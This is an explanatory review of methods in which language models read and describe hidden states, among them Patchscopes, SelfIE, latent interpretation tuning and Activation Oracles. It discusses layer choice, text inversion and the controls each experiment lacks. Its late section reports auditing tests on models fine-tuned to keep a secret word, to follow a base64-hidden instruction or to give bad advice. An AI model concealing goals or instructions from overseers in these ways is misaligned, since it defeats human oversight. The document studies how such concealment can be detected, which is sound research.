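*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) describes a very similar method, developed at about the same time. It uses a chat model's ability to summarize a user's message, but replaces the message with a hidden state. The user's turn consists of five placeholder tokens, and the model continues a reply that begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The method inserts the same state at all five placeholders, in layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Apart from the repeated placeholder, this is a Patchscope with the identity function and a fixed target layer.

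A model that has begun a sentence tends to carry on with whatever usually follows. If it reads a state as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the state. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word t of the output a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(t | prompt, earlier words, inserted state) − P(t | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the state and 0.05 without it. Its score is 0.85, so the state was responsible for the word. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.60 with the state and 0.58 without it, its score is only 0.02, because "a popular tourist" already makes the word likely. A low score does not prove that the state lacked the information. The state might well encode that Everest attracts tourists, but this would not raise the score much if the earlier words already made "attraction" likely.

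Chen and colleagues tested the method on stories from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Each story describes a series of actions that leave an object in one of two states, such as a door that is open or closed. They saved the hidden state at the last mention of the object and asked the model to choose between the two options. It was right 60 to 80 percent of the time and did better with later source layers. This was about as good as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, which is respectable for a method that needs no training. But guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the lower end of the range is weak.

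Smaller models did worse, partly because they followed the instruction less often. LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters chose neither option in 27 percent of its responses, compared with 4 percent for the 70-billion version. When Chen and colleagues excluded these responses, the models had similar accuracy. A readout can therefore be wrong or useless because the model is bad at describing the hidden state, even if the state contains the information.

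The SelfIE paper's best evidence that its readouts reflect something the model uses comes from an editing experiment. The researchers told the model to treat humans as more important than aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then changed the weights of layer 6 so that it would produce a state that SelfIE had interpreted as an idea about equality. After the edit, the model treated humans and aliens equally in 96 of the scenarios. Using randomly chosen states instead achieved this in only one. The readouts were evidently much better than chance for choosing states, although editing one preference is a narrow test.

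### Choosing the layer

Both groups found that patching works less well when the hidden state is inserted at a late layer. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' attribute tests, early to middle layers worked best for both the source and the target. In the TextWorld test, which used an 80-layer model, inserting below layer 20 generally gave higher accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that after a late insertion, too few layers remain for the information to reach the token that produces the output.

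Ghandeharioun and colleagues point to another problem, which they call placeholder contamination. A patch at layer 20 leaves the original state of the placeholder "x" in all the layers below. The first token of the answer is predicted directly from the patched position, but later tokens attend to that position in every layer, including the lower layers that still hold the state of "x". This can interfere more as the answer gets longer. Inserting the state at layer 3, as SelfIE does, leaves the placeholder in only a few layers.

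But when a state is inserted early, the model has to process a state from layer 20, say, as if layer 3 had produced it. Chen and colleagues argue that this works because every layer adds to the same running total, which should give the layers a common format. The failures of the logit lens suggest that the format is only partly shared.

### When the prompt's usual answer wins

The wording of the target prompt can also bias the answer. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used source prompts that gave an object an unusual colour, such as purple broccoli. They inserted the state at "broccoli" into "The color of x is green or purple?" and counted how often the model gave the colour from the source prompt. They also swapped the order of the two options and averaged the results.

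Llama3-8B gave the colour from the source prompt only 23 percent of the time for objects whose usual colour it strongly preferred. Three other models did so between 37 and 48 percent of the time. On average, the rate was about 19 percent lower for these objects than for objects without a strong usual colour. Gong and colleagues conclude that the model's preference for the usual colour overrides what is in the state. This seems right if the state encodes the source prompt's colour at the chosen layer, but if it doesn't, the usual colour would be a faithful answer.

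The form of the prompt made a large difference. When Gong and colleagues replaced the two-option question with a list of examples and let the model complete it freely, Llama2-7B's rate fell from 37 to 5 percent. Some of this drop is expected, since the model could now name any colour. Instructions to rely only on the context had inconsistent effects. In a similar test with "he" and "she", one such instruction raised Llama3-8B's rate from 0 to 50 percent but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 35 to 2 percent.

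Their remedy uses a second, unpatched prompt that contains the object's name, "The color of broccoli is green or purple?". The logits for this prompt show the model's usual preference, and Gong and colleagues subtract a multiple of them:

corrected logits = (1 + α) · patched logits − α · unpatched logits

Suppose the patched prompt gives "green" a logit of 3 and "purple" 2, while the unpatched prompt gives them 4 and 1. The patch has moved the model towards "purple", but not far enough to change its answer. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 2 · 3 − 4 = 2 for "green" and 2 · 2 − 1 = 3 for "purple", so "purple" becomes the answer. The more stable of two versions of this correction raised the rate for colours from 23 to 56 percent on Llama3-8B and from 48 to 73 percent on Qwen3-4B.

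The correction could also produce the right answer for the wrong reason. If the inserted state contained no information about colour and both patched logits were 0, the same unpatched logits would give corrected values of −4 for "green" and −1 for "purple", and the model would again answer "purple". The less usual colour was always correct in these tests, so any method that steers the model away from its usual answer will score well. A good control would be to patch from "Here is a green broccoli" and check that the answer stays "green".

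Gong and colleagues also propose a way to choose the layer without trying every one. They score each layer by how clearly the logit lens favours the colour from the source prompt, and by how closely the direction that most affects the answer matches a probe's direction for the attribute. The first score gets 80 percent of the weight. This method saves computation, but it requires the correct answers and a trained probe, and part of Patchscopes' appeal was that it needed neither.

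### The size of the inserted vector

Another setting is the length of the inserted vector. Each layer computes its update from a copy of the state rescaled to a standard size, then adds the update to the original state. So the first few updates will outweigh a very short vector, while later layers will hardly change a very long one.

Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, used this by multiplying vectors by a factor before inserting them. They report that Patchscopes almost never gives a sensible description of the output of a single feedforward part, and that it sometimes fails on ordinary hidden states too. In their main example, the feedforward output at the token "Wales" was described as "Tesla, Car Company" before amplification and as "Royalty Title of a Woman", which fitted the prompt, afterward. Too much amplification distorts the vector and makes the description worse. Their software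 can try many factors and select one automatically, but trying more factors makes it more likely that one will give a plausible description by chance.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, instead learned the function f from examples while leaving the language model unchanged. They cite earlier findings that the best scale differs from vector to vector and that most vectors work only within a narrow range. One of their functions multiplies the vector by a learned number α and adds a learned vector b:

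f(h) = α · h + b

They trained such functions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with states from prompts like "Tell me about [topic]", after subtracting the average state over all topics. The model then described each topic from its vector, and it succeeded if the right topic was the closest match to the description in a search over about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. With six attempts at different scales, the untrained method succeeded for 1.3 percent of topics and the function above for 79.4 percent. A more flexible function with 16.8 million parameters reached 93.7 percent.

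In a related experiment, the vector b accounted for about 85 percent of the improvement in the training measure. Because b is the same for every input, it can't contain information about a particular topic. Presumably it leads the model to treat the inserted vector as something to describe and sets the style of the description. Style alone could improve the training measure, but it could hardly enable the model to identify the right topic among 50,000. This suggests that many failures of untrained Patchscopes come from how the vector is presented to the model and are weak evidence of what the vector contains.

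The trained function again requires labelled examples, so part of the answer may come from the training rather than the hidden state. This is less of a risk with the simple function, which treats all directions alike and has little capacity to memorize. The simple function also transferred better to a different kind of vector. When Pepper and colleagues applied functions trained on the Wikipedia topics to directions that a separate network had extracted from the model's states, the simple function gave better descriptions than the flexible one.

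Researchers who use Patchscopes without training need other ways to handle noisy output. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that continuations from early layers can mention the target entity by coincidence. The study therefore repeats each patch three times, filters the continuations by their similarity to one another, and reports results with and without the filter.

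## Patchscopes is applied to entity names and two-step questions

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used Patchscopes to trace how a model identifies what a name refers to, and to correct its answers to questions that require recalling two facts in sequence.

### From "Wales" to Diana

In "Diana, Princess of Wales", the hidden state at the last token incorporates the rest of the name layer by layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to find the layer at which that state represents the whole name.

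They took the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. The source prompt was just the subject's name. The target prompt gave three names with short descriptions, beginning with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ended in "x". For each of the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B, they saved the state at the name's last token, inserted it at "x" in the same layer, and had the model write a description. The table shows two of the results, slightly shortened.

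| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" | "Paris Hilton" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country in the United Kingdom | "y: a type of pasta" |
| 2 | Country in the United Kingdom | Hospitality company |
| 3 | Country in Europe | Hotel chain founded by Conrad Hilton |
| 4 | Title held by queens | Hotel and resorts company |
| 5 | Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales | Socialite and television personality |
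| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Socialite and television personality |
| 7 | – | Placeholder for a variable or concept |
| 10 | – | "x is a placeholder" |

The descriptions of Diana cover more and more of the name. The first three fit "Wales" alone, the next two need "Princess" as well, and the last one names the person.

The second run can add details that weren't in the patched state, so the early outputs shouldn't be read as the model's first guesses. For "Will Smith", the layer-1 output began with "sonian", which turns "Smith" into "Smithsonian", and went on to describe a museum. The state only had to identify the token "Smith", and the second run could supply the rest. The same problem affects the last step for Diana. If the state conveys only "Princess of Wales", the model might well add the most famous holder of the title by itself, so the layer-6 output doesn't prove that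 "Diana" had reached the last token. Repeating the test with a less famous Princess of Wales would settle this.

The researchers scored the outputs for all 400 names against short Wikipedia descriptions using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If Wikipedia's description is "American rapper and actor", the output "American actor and rapper" shares only two of four words in order and scores 0.5, while the wrong description "American rapper and dancer" scores 0.75. ROUGE-L is therefore crude for single descriptions, but a score based on sentence meaning showed similar trends across layers.

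The scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones throughout, as expected if the model knows little about them.

### Why the descriptions get worse again

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from placeholder contamination, the interference from what remains of "x" below the patch. The outputs for "Paris Hilton" from layer 7 onwards support this, because they describe the placeholder. The outputs for "Dwayne Johnson" at layer 7 and "James Bond" at layer 10 also describe it.

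But in this experiment, states from later layers, such as layer 9, are also inserted at later layers, so the scores could be falling because the states themselves have become harder to read. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models put words together, offers a partial check. It used the target prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and fed the saved state in as input, which leaves no trace of the placeholder in the layers above. The success rate also peaked early, at layer 7 of Llama-2-7B, and then declined. Contamination from the placeholder is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although repeating a word is a different task from describing a person.

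Ghandeharioun and colleagues left open whether another placeholder would help. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) tried several in a related patching set-up and found that the choice made little difference as long as the token was neutral. Moving the patch away from the placeholder's position consistently made results worse. Contamination is still possible, since all neutral placeholders might interfere about equally.

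### How words form from several tokens

Words split into several tokens pose the same problem as names, on a smaller scale. Llama-2 splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", and Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the state at "appiness" is enough for the model to write the whole word. This is a stricter test than describing Diana, because the model might predict the "h" but is unlikely to add "un" unless the state contains it.

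With states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64 percent of such words correctly. For 22.6 percent of the words, it failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no unified representation of those words. But Patchscopes can also fail because of how the vector is presented, so 22.6 percent is better treated as an upper limit on the share of words that lack one.

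They also trained a simple classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces, such as a real prefix with the wrong ending. It was 89 percent accurate on the last token's state at layer 13, but only 61 percent on the state of the token before it. The signal therefore seems to depend on the complete word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that information about the individual tokens disappears at the last token of multi-token words and names, which may be a side effect of this process.

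In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used ordinary activation patching to find out which parts of the model assemble a word from its pieces. They artificially split words that Llama-2-7B stores as one token and compared the resulting state with the state for the intact word. Splitting "poor" into "po" and "or" produces a state close to that of the intact word, while splitting "error" into "err" and "or" produces one far from the original. Both pairs end in "or", so any difference at that token must come from the first piece, through attention.

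In pairs like this, they copied the output of a single attention part in layer 1 (counting from 0) from the successful run into the failed one. This closed 53 percent of the gap to the successful word. In pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, but copying the same layer's feedforward output closed 53 percent. Evidently, attention brings in the earlier piece and the feedforward part combines it with the last one.

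When the whole state was copied instead, 80 percent of the gap had closed by layer 2 for words split into two pieces and by layer 6 for words split into six. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested showed this division of work, although models with an older method of encoding word order needed more layers. These layer numbers fit the early layers at which Vicuna's descriptions became accurate. But they aren't direct evidence about names, because the method compares each word with a single-token version of it, and "Diana, Princess of Wales" has none.

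### Reading a small model with a larger one

If a model describes its own states badly, a more capable model might do better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this within two model families. Vicuna 13B's states have more dimensions than Vicuna 7B's, so they first learned a linear map plus a constant to convert the smaller model's states into the larger model's.

The first test was next-token prediction. With the best combinations of layers, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's actual prediction about 70 percent of the time for Vicuna and 80 percent for Pythia. Inserting the smaller model's hidden state into an early layer of the larger model worked best.

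In the entity experiment, Vicuna 13B generally described the 7B model's states better than the 7B model did, for both popular and rare names. Using the larger model did not help for Pythia, where the 6.9-billion-parameter version described its own states better than the 12-billion version described its own. The researchers speculate that the larger Pythia leans towards predicting output at the expense of processing its input, but they did not test this.

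The improvement for Vicuna may be because the larger model is better at putting the state into words, or because it stores more facts about the subject. If a state identifies a little-known band, Vicuna 13B could add the band's genre even if Vicuna 7B had never learned it. That would raise the score without revealing anything more about the smaller model.

### Repairing a two-step question

To complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model has to identify Microsoft and then recall who runs it. Vicuna 13B failed at this. In an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference slides, the model generated its own four multiple-choice options and chose "A person named 'Jim'".

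Their repair runs the two parts of the question separately:

1. Run the model on "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and save the state at "Script", which by some layer may represent Microsoft.
2. Run it on "The current CEO of" and, at a chosen layer, replace the state at "of" with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue. In the example, it now names Satya Nadella.

This could help because a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token. If the model identifies Microsoft only in a middle layer, the earlier layers that might have retrieved its CEO have already run. Inserting the state at an early layer of the second run lets those layers process it.

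The patch produced the right answer for 50 percent of the test questions. The unpatched model answered 19.57 percent correctly, or 35.71 percent when the prompt began with "Let's think step by step."

These figures come from only 46 questions, so the 50 percent is 23 questions and the 19.57 percent is 9. Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-step questions but kept only those for which Vicuna could answer both steps separately. The test is also uneven, since 33 of the 46 questions ask first which country a food comes from and then for that country's capital, largest city, language or currency.

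This baseline's 35.71 percent cannot be a share of all 46 questions, since 16 correct answers would give 34.78 percent and 17 would give 36.96. Scores of 5 out of 14 or 15 out of 42 would fit, so perhaps the figure leaves out some questions. An appendix breaks down the 46 questions by type but gives no separate count for this baseline.

The step-by-step baseline was also at a disadvantage because the researchers cut every output off after 20 tokens, which is barely enough to state the first step. The patch counted as a success if any combination of source and target layer worked. With 40 layers, this allows up to 1,600 attempts per question, compared with one for each baseline. The researchers also knew where the first step of each question ended, because they had built the questions themselves. They acknowledge this last advantage and call the experiment a proof of concept, not a competitor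 to step-by-step reasoning.

Some of the 23 successes could be luck, especially where the answer is a common language or a large capital. Luck probably doesn't explain most of them, because they were concentrated at target layers 6 to 16, and lucky successes would be less likely to cluster there. A good control would be to insert the state for a different country and count how often the original answer still appears.

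Later researchers can at least separate these advantages. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patches states from a model's written reasoning and varies the number of locations tried and the number of tokens the model may write afterwards. Given enough tokens, the best location in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71 percent of the examples in one setting and 80 percent in another, while no location in the later quarters recovered more than 24 percent. A low token limit would have hidden much of this difference, because the model needs more tokens to reach a solution from the early states.

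### Does the first step finish too late?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), including Patchscopes co-author Geva, studied the problem on a much larger scale in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-step queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from "Imagine" to John Lennon, the bridge entity, and from him to Yoko Ono.

A model might answer correctly without taking both steps, for instance because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together. The researchers therefore removed queries that a model could still answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". For each of six models, they then drew one group of remaining queries that the model answered correctly, and another for which it answered each step correctly on its own but failed on the full query.

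They then applied the description Patchscope to the state at "Imagine" in every layer and checked whether the output named John Lennon. It did for 41 to 78 percent of queries, depending on the model and group, and mostly with states from early layers. At the last token, "is", the final answer usually appeared only in middle or later layers. To check that information moves between the two tokens, they blocked attention from "is" to "Imagine" in windows of seven layers. They detected the transfer by this or one of two other measures in 71 to 97 percent of cases.

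Biran and colleagues think that failures occur when the model finishes the first step too late, so that the remaining layers lack the fact needed for the second step. They tested this with back-patching, in which they ran the query, saved a state from a later layer, and ran the same query again with that state inserted at the same token in an earlier layer. Unlike the repair of the Visual Basic question, back-patching does not require splitting the prompt. When applied at the last token, it also does not require knowing where the first step ends.

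| Model | Layers | Bridge first decoded, right answers | Bridge first decoded, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired at end of first step | Wrong answers repaired at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
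| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The third and fourth columns give the average layer at which the Patchscope first found the bridge entity. These averages support the study's title only weakly. The bridge entity appeared later for wrong answers in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and earlier in the other two. The averages exclude every query for which the Patchscope never found the bridge entity.

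The repairs are more persuasive, but a repair also counts as a success if any pair of layers works. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source layer is later than the target, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. Biran and colleagues report that accuracy stayed at 100 percent on queries the model already answered correctly. Under the same rule, this only means that at least one patch left each answer intact, so it doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. They did not report a control that patched in unrelated states, which would have shown how often trying hundreds of patches produces the right answer by chance.

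When the model answered incorrectly, the Patchscope still found the correct final answer at the last token in 33 to 65 percent of cases. In some of these cases, the model may have completed both steps and then produced a different answer. In others, the state may have contained only John Lennon and the relation, and the Patchscope's second run completed the last step itself. Only the second explanation fits the idea that the original run had too few suitable layers left.

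Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair of layers will work. They expect step-by-step prompting to be far more effective for anyone who only wants correct answers.

### When the second step can use the first

Several later studies support the view that models perform the lookups one after another. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) used probes and interventions to show that models look up the bridge entities layer by layer, so each additional step requires more layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens and found that after layer 5 of its model, the probability of the second relation's own token fell and that of the final answer rose.

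Two-step reasoning can also fail for reasons other than timing. The state that leads a model to write "John Lennon" may differ from the state it has after reading "John Lennon", and the second step may need the latter. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) tested this by replacing the state of the bridge entity in a second-step prompt with the state from the end of the first step, much as in the Visual Basic repair. The patch failed completely on combinations that had not appeared in training. The remedy was to add training examples in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself.

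Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar mismatch in models that had just learned a new fact. A model fine-tuned on the claim that a person is now a citizen of Japan can repeat the claim almost perfectly, but it answers only about 30 percent of questions like "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?"

Shi first looked for the layers at which the second step can use a bridge entity. He took the entity's state from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of the phrase that describes the country. In Qwen2.5-7B, this helped at layers 2 to 10 and failed at late layers. Early target layers also worked best in the two previous repair experiments.

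He then made the same replacement in the fine-tuned models, at one layer within that range. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54 or 55 percent. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20 percent. This control, which the earlier repairs lacked, makes luck or a general disturbance an unlikely explanation for the gain.

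In these models the bridge is wrong rather than late. After ordinary fine-tuning, the state at layer 24, where Qwen2.5-7B finishes using the bridge, was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38 percent of questions. Shi therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls this state towards the one the model has when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 71 percent. The original model scored 54 percent on the same questions with its original facts.

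## Li et al. ask whether the descriptions come from the model being read

A Patchscope's answer can include facts that the second run added. Li et al. generalized this into an objection to verbalizers, the language models that describe hidden states in words. A verbalizer might recover the input text from the hidden states and then answer from its own knowledge. Later papers call this text inversion.

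In one of their examples, the input mentions a person called Alice, and the question is which country she comes from. If the hidden states contain what the model being read has learned about Alice, a correct answer reveals something about that model. If they contain only her name, a verbalizer that learned about Alice in its own training can give the same answer. Only the first answer conveys privileged information, which the hidden states provide and the input text alone does not. (Li and colleagues' definition also excludes anything one could find out by prompting the model, but their experiments mainly test whether the text is enough.)

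### A trained verbalizer and an untrained one

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes, which leaves the verbalizer unchanged, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LIT in 2024 together with LatentQA, the task of answering open questions about hidden states. Their data contain conversations in which an assistant follows an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The data also include questions about the assistant, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and their answers, such as "Formal and professional". LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer correctly when given the hidden states and the question.

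The two methods also differ in their inputs and scoring. LIT takes the states of all the input's tokens at one layer, inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer, and produces one answer. Patchscopes inserts the state of a single token. As in the original study, it is scored as correct if inserting the state at any target layer gives the right answer.

### Answers from the text alone

The first test used six of the attribute tasks from the Patchscopes study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct each read their own hidden states. As a baseline, each model received the input text and the question but no hidden states.

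In the second test, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input text from layer-15 states. They then gave the reconstructed text to Llama, again without any hidden states. The table shows the accuracies for Llama. T5-Base, a small older model, produced the reconstructions from one state, and Llama itself produced those from all states.

| Task | Patchscopes (one state) | Text rebuilt from one state | LIT (all states) | Text rebuilt from all states | Original text |
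|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
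| **Average** | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The text-only model did as well on average as LIT and far better than Patchscopes. For Ministral, the text-only model averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

The comparison with LIT is fairer than the one with Patchscopes. The text-only model was given the whole input, while Patchscopes was given only one token's state, which may not contain everything in the text. But Patchscopes had 32 attempts, one for each of Llama's layers. The text-only model was also at a disadvantage because it tended to write long answers and only the first 20 tokens counted.

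Li and colleagues conclude that neither method outperforms the text-only baseline. This is true of the averages, but LIT was significantly better on athletes' positions and sports. It might have used information in the hidden states for those questions, or its training in answering briefly might have helped.

The reconstruction results show that the hidden states contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to work by text inversion, but not that LIT works this way, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Li and colleagues also say that reconstruction always scores higher when both methods use only layer 15, but their figures include exceptions, such as athletes' sports, where LIT scored 0.83 and the reconstructed text scored 0.76.

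### Giving the two models different knowledge

If the verbalizer has the same knowledge as the model being read, we can't tell from its answers which model the knowledge came from. For their third test, Li and colleagues therefore invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They wrote biographies and interviews containing these facts, fine-tuned only the model being read on them, and had the verbalizer use that model's hidden states to answer questions about the people.

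They made three versions of this dataset, PersonaQA. In the first, the facts fit the names, so someone could guess a person's country from the name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and their attributes are made up. They then repeated the experiment on a larger set of made-up people, first teaching the facts to both models, and then only to the verbalizer. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

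| Who learned the facts | Facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model being read | Fit the names | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Model being read | Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Model being read | Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | Made up | – | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer | Made up | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |

In the first row, LIT named the right country 72 percent of the time, twice as often as the text-only model, but after the shuffling its accuracy for countries fell to 3 percent. Li and colleagues also scored the verbalizers' answers about the shuffled people against the original facts, which this version of the model being read had never learned. The answers matched the original facts better than the ones the model had learned, so the verbalizers were evidently guessing from the names. Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, but there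 are few common sports and games, and it had many attempts.

The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence, because a correct answer required the verbalizer to write made-up words it had never seen. That might be impossible even if the verbalizer detected the right information.

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the verbalizers, which scored no higher when the model being read had learned the facts than when it had not. In the last row, any success beyond guessing must come from the verbalizer recovering the name and recalling the facts from its own memory. Guessing may account for much of that success, however, since each attribute in the larger dataset had at most ten possible values. A linear probe on the hidden states averaged only about 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to read from those states by any method. If so, the test is weaker evidence about verbalizers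 in particular.

### Reading one model family with another

A verbalizer from a different family would have different knowledge, which could help separate the two sources. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had some success with a larger model from the same family. Li and colleagues tried to read Llama's hidden states with Ministral. For Patchscopes, they converted the states with a learned linear map, as the earlier study had. For LIT, they trained Ministral directly on Llama's states.

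LIT's accuracies fell to between 0.00 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read itself. Patchscopes scored between 0.00 and 0.14, but its accuracy could not have fallen much, because it was already low within Llama with a single pair of layers.

Despite this failure, a model can learn to read states from another family. T5-Base, which is from a different family than Llama, reconstructed enough text from Llama's states to support many correct answers. It was trained on 8.8 million passages, so LIT may have failed because it had too little training data or the wrong kind.

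### What a better test needs

The attribute tasks cannot show that a verbalizer conveys privileged information, because the text is enough to answer them. Li et al. are careful not to make the stronger claim that the hidden states contain no such information. Like a control task for a probe, their text-only baseline measures how well the reader model can answer without the hidden states.

We also learn little from a high score on such tasks because anyone can work out from the text that the currency of the United States is the dollar, without knowing whether a given model has retrieved "dollar" by layer 15 or retrieved something wrong. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs on which the two models give different answers. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the other model's states, that would be evidence that it is using them.

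### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether a verbalizer does better with more varied training. Their oracles are fine-tuned copies of the models they read: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each learned from about a million examples, with hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The examples came from three tasks:

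- answering the LatentQA questions about an assistant's instructions
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the tokens whose states the oracle receives

The third task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. It also trains the oracle directly to recover text, so these oracles can do some text inversion.

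The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each hidden state. After the second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the state v to the placeholder's own state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, which is 5 if h = (3, 4). If v = (0, 20), the sum is (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9), and v = (0, 2) would give the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length, which avoids vectors that are too long or too short. Overwriting h, as Patchscopes does, made the vectors grow too long during training.

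### Secrets that the text does not contain

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on the original models' hidden states, then applied them to copies fine-tuned to have a secret. The oracles had not learned the secret in training, and in most of the tests it was not in the input text either.

One test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B from an earlier study by Cywiński and colleagues. Each copy plays a game called Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. That instruction is in the prompt, encoded in base64, so an oracle could in principle recover the code from the hidden states and decode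 it, which isn't possible in the Taboo test.

Another test used copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between the original model's states and the copy's on the same prompt, which largely removes the effect of the text itself. The oracle had not been trained on such differences. An automated investigator that used its answers scored an average of 2 out of 5, enough to identify the subject of the bad advice. An existing method built for such comparisons did equally well but needed tuning for each task.

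Karvonen and colleagues also replied to Li and colleagues by rebuilding the shuffled version of PersonaQA with 100 people. On the open models, an untrained verbalizer answered about 5 percent of the open-ended questions correctly, and the oracles answered about 14 percent. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, though with that model the smaller training sets worked about as well as the full one.

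Part of the rise from 5 to 14 percent could be better guessing, because a verbalizer trained to answer questions is more likely to name a food when asked for one. But the oracles also clearly did better than Patchscopes when they had to choose between two answers. Karvonen and colleagues add that the fine-tuned models' own knowledge was brittle. These models answered over 80 percent of open questions correctly but were near chance when the same facts were put as yes-or-no questions, so their states may not have represented the facts clearly.

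The variety of the training data seems to matter. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three tasks did best. When Karvonen and colleagues held the number of training examples at 400,000 for Qwen3-8B, adding the token-prediction task still improved most scores.

### Text inversion and vague answers

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix two common faults of these oracles, which invent details and give answers too vague to be wrong. They partly blame the LatentQA data, because many of its questions ask about details of a prompt that the hidden states may not contain, which could train an oracle to guess. To replace this data, they have a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text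 of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the hidden states for that part.

They also used states from five layers, trained on text the model itself wrote, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors. On their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, these changes raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for specific answers rose only from 0.076 to 0.205, so vagueness is still a serious problem. A score for avoiding invented details rose from 69 to 85 percent.

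It remains unresolved whether the oracle relies on text inversion, which means recovering the text from the hidden states and answering from that. As a control, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same questions but gave it all of the preceding text instead of the hidden states. It performed similarly to the oracle, but they ran this test early in the project and don't consider it strong evidence. They also found that oracles trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

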